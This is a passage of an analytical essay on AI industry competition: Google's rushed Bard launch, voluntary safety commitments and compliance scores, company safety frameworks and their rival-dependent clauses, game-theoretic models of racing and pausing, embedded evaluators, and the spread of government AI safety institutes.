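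Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, reportedly told her team in December that the company might have to compromise to release products faster. Child-safety standards would stay at 100%, but a score of 80 or 85% on fairness might be enough. People familiar with the matter said that in March she overruled her team's assessment that Bard was not ready. Gennai replied that she had added to the list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited, experimental launch.

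Microsoft had also received warnings. The New York Times' *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution* dates concerns about the technology behind Microsoft's planned chatbot to ten months before the Bard objections, about six months before ChatGPT came out. Microsoft therefore cannot have got the idea of launching a chatbot from ChatGPT's success, although that success may have sped up the launch.

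### Why Google followed

The best evidence of racing is that Google overruled its reviewers' objections to Bard. In a cascade, Google would have set the objections aside because it took OpenAI's choice to launch as better evidence, but that launch could not show whether Bard's diving advice was safe. According to employees, Google's leaders accepted more risk because they now had more to lose by waiting, not because they had decided the reviewers were wrong.

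Google's response to public bad news also fits racing better than a cascade, because it still opened Bard to users within weeks of the telescope error and the fall in Alphabet's shares. This is only a weak test, however, since Google already knew that chatbots made mistakes, and one more mistake gave no evidence about whether people wanted them.

Learning helps explain the timing. Google knew what its own chatbot could do, but until ChatGPT came out it had much less evidence about how many people would use one, or how readily they would forgive its errors. According to Bloomberg's sources, Google's leaders decided that the public might excuse flaws in products the company called "experiments". Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, has since said that in a different world Google would probably have launched its chatbot a few months later (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as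 Google's Gemini surges*). If Pichai is right, ChatGPT mostly changed when Google launched its chatbot.

ChatGPT's popularity was both evidence of demand and a threat to Google, which makes learning and racing hard to separate. Baidu, by contrast, was not about to lose many users in mainland China to ChatGPT, because OpenAI did not offer it there. *Are we racing toward AI catastrophe?* (2023) still lists Baidu among the companies that ChatGPT prompted to compete. Without internal records, there is no good way to tell whether Baidu had learned that people wanted chatbots or feared that another Chinese company would launch one first.

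Concern for its reputation seems to have given Google reasons both to delay a chatbot and to release one. Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, said that Google had hesitated because it did not want to release a system that said false or toxic things. After ChatGPT's release, having no chatbot may have looked worse than having a flawed one. Investors and analysts compared the two companies, and one analyst told Reuters that Google seemed to have "fallen asleep" on putting AI into search.

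Google's situation met the basic condition for reputational herding, but Alphabet's share price does not show that reputation drove the launch of Bard. The shares fell two days after Google announced Bard, too late to have prompted it, and investors may have expected Google to lose search revenue. Google's leaders could have feared being compared unfavorably with rivals beforehand, but accounts from inside the company mention competition far more often.

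Google's fear of losing search users may have been exaggerated. In February 2023 Nadella boasted that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI would make Google "dance". By October, *Satya Nadella wanted to make Google dance* (Oreskovic, 2023) reported Nadella's testimony about how powerful Google still was in search. But a company can race because of a threat that never materialises, as the United States did with Soviet missiles.

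The precipice model fits these launches only in part. Like Sputnik, ChatGPT revealed a rival close enough to worry about, and Google lowered its standards. But a disaster in the model harms every team equally, whereas Bard's telescope error hurt Google and seems to have helped Microsoft. Because its mistakes could help a rival, Google had a stronger reason to be careful than any team in the model has, yet it launched Bard over its reviewers' objections.

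After Google's new Gemini 3 model performed well, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" of his own in December 2025. He delayed other projects, including advertising, to improve ChatGPT. ChatGPT already had 800 million weekly users, so OpenAI did not have to infer from Google's actions that people wanted chatbots.

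## How safety commitments spread among companies and governments

In July 2023, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and four other companies made the same eight public safety promises on the same day. Companies have since made several more rounds of these voluntary commitments, which no law enforces. Governments organised most of the rounds, so companies may have acted alike because the same officials asked them to, not because they copied each other.

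### What the companies promised

The other four signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Inflection and Meta, according to AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a copy of the White House fact sheet. All seven companies promised to test their models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, share information about risks, and guard their model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy. They also promised to reward outsiders who reported flaws, mark AI-generated sound and images, publish what each model could and could not do, research risks to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as climate change.

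The full text, which OpenAI published, was less demanding than this list suggests. Its promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than any already released, so a company that was catching up could launch a new flagship model that those promises didn't cover. The companies also intended to keep the promises only until regulations on the same issues took effect.

Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Adobe, signed the voluntary commitments on 12 September 2023. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called them a "bridge to government action" and said the administration was preparing an executive order. Apple joined in July 2024.

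A week after the second signing, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework, which is a company's published policy linking dangerous capabilities in its models to the safeguards it will apply. OpenAI was developing its own by late October, according to AGORA's copy of *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* (2023), an update OpenAI wrote for Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

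At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks before a third summit in France in early 2025. Under the terms in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each company would say which severe risks it considered intolerable and how it would avoid them. If it could not avoid them, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Four more companies joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

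### Whether they kept the promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence that each of the 16 signatories had met them by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. Company scores averaged 53% and ranged from 83% (OpenAI) to 13% (Apple).

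Companies did worst on guarding model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only the lower figure is possible, because none of the other five companies scored above two-thirds. The next lowest average was 34%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. The highest was 92%, for marking AI-generated content, but many companies passed only because they made no audio or image models.

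A low score may reflect secrecy, since a company with good security has reasons not to describe it. The scores also don't show whether signing changed anything, because nobody scored the same companies before they signed. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect the first group scored higher because it already worked in ways that fitted the promises.

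Four developers agreed at the Bletchley summit to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

*Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI-testing nonprofit METR, lists frameworks from 12 of the 20 Seoul signatories, the same number as in December 2025. The signatories not listed include France's Mistral and all three Chinese companies. IBM and Samsung have published documents, but METR does not count these documents as frameworks for severe risks.

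Publishing a framework is also easier than making definite commitments in it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, and the wording was often too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept its commitments.

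### Why they signed

The companies that signed the White House commitments could not have been acting on evidence from earlier signers that the practices work. The first seven signed together, so they had no earlier signers to learn from. The next eight signed 53 days later, far too soon to know whether the commitments had made any model safer. At most, they could have learned that signing had not harmed the first seven.

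Learning is a better explanation for the frameworks, since Anthropic's was public and other companies could borrow from it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a shared structure of "if-then commitments", in which a company promises a particular response if its models reach a particular level of capability. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks. But Anthropic's policy was then less than a year old, too new for them to know how well it worked. They could copy its format, or feel that they ought to have a framework too.

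Some companies may have signed because they feared being the one that did not, since the White House published the signatories' names. Apple is the most suggestive case. It signed a year after the first seven companies, following the launch of its own AI product, Apple Intelligence, and came last in Wang's scoring. This is consistent with Apple signing because people had started comparing it with other AI companies, although the White House may not have asked it earlier. Public naming does not always make companies act, however. METR publishes the names of the Seoul signatories without a framework, and eight companies remain on that list.

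Government pressure explains the timing best. Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May 2023, two months before the companies signed their commitments, and the administration was openly preparing an executive order and legislation. The safety frameworks also followed a government timetable. Companies had promised to publish them by early 2025, and they announced over half of the 12 frameworks that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Anthropic, though, published its framework before any summit had asked for one. New laws have also led to more recent frameworks. OpenAI (2026), for example, has published a separate one to show how it meets new rules in California and the European Union.

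Companies may also have wanted to bind their rivals. A company that thinks precautions are worthwhile but costly is better off if its competitors have to take them too. This motive is a weak explanation for the 2023 signatures, because the White House set no penalties and created no way to check compliance. It is a much better explanation for what OpenAI and Anthropic later wrote into their frameworks.

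### Why cheap promises spread faster

Suppose that 15 companies are considering a public promise, and that a company that doesn't sign loses one unit of reputation for every company that does. If keeping the promise is as bad for a company as losing three units of reputation, then once four companies have signed, the rest are better off signing too. If keeping it is as bad as losing 20 units, no company will sign just to protect its reputation, because even the last holdout would lose only 14. A government that persuades seven companies to sign together can therefore lead the other eight to make the easier promise, but not the harder one.

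A company can also sign a demanding promise and then not keep it, if outsiders see the signature but not what the company does afterwards. Wang's results are consistent with this. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise the models, but only Anthropic gave public evidence of a programme to detect threats from its own staff.

Racing would also lead companies to sign safety commitments more readily than they comply with them, because security takes money and staff away from the next model, while signing takes almost none. The gap between signing and complying is therefore poor evidence of whether companies are motivated by reputation or by racing.

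### Promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that allows it to relax its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets four conditions. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". If that means more protective than the rival's, two companies with the same clause should not be able to lead each other to weaken their safeguards step by step, provided both apply it honestly. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause still drew criticism.

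Semafor reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training a model that reached a dangerous threshold unless it could be sure the model was safe. It quoted an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this the most significant update yet to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy.

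Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that could replace its research staff, for example, Anthropic plans ambitious research projects on security. Its much stronger recommendation for the industry is that developers should be able to argue convincingly that even attackers backed by a leading state are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by stealing a model. Anthropic says it cannot commit to such standards alone, but it has made further commitments that apply when it is confident that other relevant developers are meeting them.

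OpenAI's clause loosens its safeguards if a rival is careless, while Anthropic's tightens its safeguards if its rivals are careful. Both clauses are strategic because they depend on what rivals do, not on what rivals know. If a competitor released a dangerous model without safeguards, OpenAI would learn that keeping its own now put it at a greater disadvantage or did less good for the world, but it would not learn whether safeguards were necessary.

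Anthropic justifies its change by arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that this has not happened yet. Its reasoning may be sincere, but a company that wanted to escape a burdensome promise for other reasons could make the same argument.

### When both firms would rather stop

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with this exchange and models why such an agreement might be so hard to reach.

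Two firms develop a technology at the same constant speed until each chooses to stop, and a firm that stops cannot restart. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. The risk of disaster per unit of time depends on the more advanced firm's technology, and it rises or stays constant as that technology advances. Once both firms have stopped, the risk ends and they keep earning from what they have built.

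A firm keeps developing, whatever its rival does, until the hazard exceeds the rate at which further development would raise its profits. After that, it wants to stop if its rival also stops. Stopping alone is much less attractive, because the rival keeps taking its customers and the danger continues.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the hazard overtakes the gain from development at

t = (1/κ) × ln[(β + γ/2) / λ₀]

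where β measures how much better technology enlarges the market, γ how strongly it draws customers from the rival, λ₀ the initial hazard and κ how fast the hazard grows. Let β be 0.3, λ₀ 0.2 and κ 0.4. If technology does not move customers between the firms (γ = 0), t is 1.0. If γ is 1, t is 3.5, and the hazard by then is 0.8 instead of 0.3. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither goes past t, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will follow.

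Slow detection weakens this assurance. A firm that stops is stuck with its old technology until its rival notices, and the rival may meanwhile cause a disaster. If detection is slow enough, neither firm gains by stopping first, and racing until disaster strikes becomes one possible equilibrium. When detection is fast, the firms still stop a little late because each would prefer the other to stop first, but the average delay shrinks roughly in proportion to the detection time.

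Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm doubt whether its rival is the kind that would ever stop. They find three zones:

- With low trust, every equilibrium is a race to disaster.
- With medium trust, the firms may stop together at once or race forever, depending on what each expects of the other.
- With high trust, stopping first can pay, which limits the chance that two willing firms race forever. If the odds that a rival is willing are twice the minimum for this zone, that chance is at most 25%.

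Faster detection changes the boundaries between these zones, and not always for the better. If time is measured in years, the hazard in one set of the paper's numbers amounts to a 63% chance of disaster in a year of development. If each firm sees an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop, the outcomes are as follows.

| Average time to notice that a rival has stopped | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
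| More than 2.3 years | The firms stop together at once, or race until disaster |
| Between 7 months and 2.3 years | Only a race until disaster |
| Less than 7 months | The firms no longer stop together, but one can stop first and a willing rival will follow when it notices |

The middle row is worse than the first because a firm can cheat on a plan to stop together by carrying on until it sees that its rival has stopped. When news is slow, waiting for confirmation means risking disaster for years, so a firm does better to stop as planned. Quicker news makes waiting less risky, so both firms wait and neither stops. Stopping first is worthwhile only when news is faster still, because a willing rival will then soon follow.

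So little trust is enough in this example only because the danger is so extreme. With a two-year detection time, the low-trust zone ends at about 9%. If the chance of disaster falls to 42% a year and nothing else changes, the zone ends at 44% under the same formulas. A milder danger is easier to survive, but it gives firms less reason to risk trusting each other.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that knowing rivals' capabilities usually makes a race more dangerous. In Fudenberg and Koh's first paper, firms instead need to know whether a rival has stopped. Knowledge of capabilities matters again in their second paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), which models firms that can pause and resume development while safety research advances steadily. Disaster threatens only when the leading technology is ahead of safety research. Keeping to a safe pace is harder if firms can hide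 their newest models for a while, because a firm that breaks the pace can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

### Pacing, the accord and the embedded evaluators

Amodei proposed such a slowdown in his September 2026 essay *We must pace the frontier*. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Sam Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon publicly supported it, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies.

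Hassabis had expressed much the same view in January, so herding may not fully explain the chief executives' quick agreement. Their public support for pacing also gives rivals little reason to trust each other more, because someone who never intended to slow down could offer it just as easily.

On 29 September, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, another set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

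In the meantime, Anthropic and OpenAI had let in independent evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

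OpenAI may have copied Anthropic, but the accord came before both announcements and may have caused both. Agreements with four organisations also probably took more than a month to negotiate. Whatever the motive, embedded evaluators can see models that a company has not released, which earlier promises did not make possible. If evaluators are allowed to tell rivals enough about these models, they could reduce how long a company can hide a lead. However, *Racing to Ruin* gives a reason not to assume that a modest improvement in detection will help.

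### How governments copied each other

Governments have converged too. Dods Political Intelligence's *AI Seoul Summit Rundown* reports that ten countries and the European Union agreed at Seoul to launch a network of AI safety institutes, public bodies that several of them had created since the Bletchley summit six months earlier.

Political scientists usually explain the spread of a policy between countries by learning, competition, emulation or pressure. Six months was too short to learn whether the institutes reduced any risk. Emulation, the closest equivalent to reputational herding among states, is a more likely explanation than learning because the summits gave governments an audience and a deadline. Joining also became more useful as others joined, because countries with institutes could share tests and staff. As in a race, each country's decision changed what the others stood to gain,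 but in this case joining helped them.

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the US Commerce Department renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. Both governments also shifted their institutes' focus toward national security. The US may have been imitating Britain, but the new US administration that took office in January had its own reasons to drop the word "safety".
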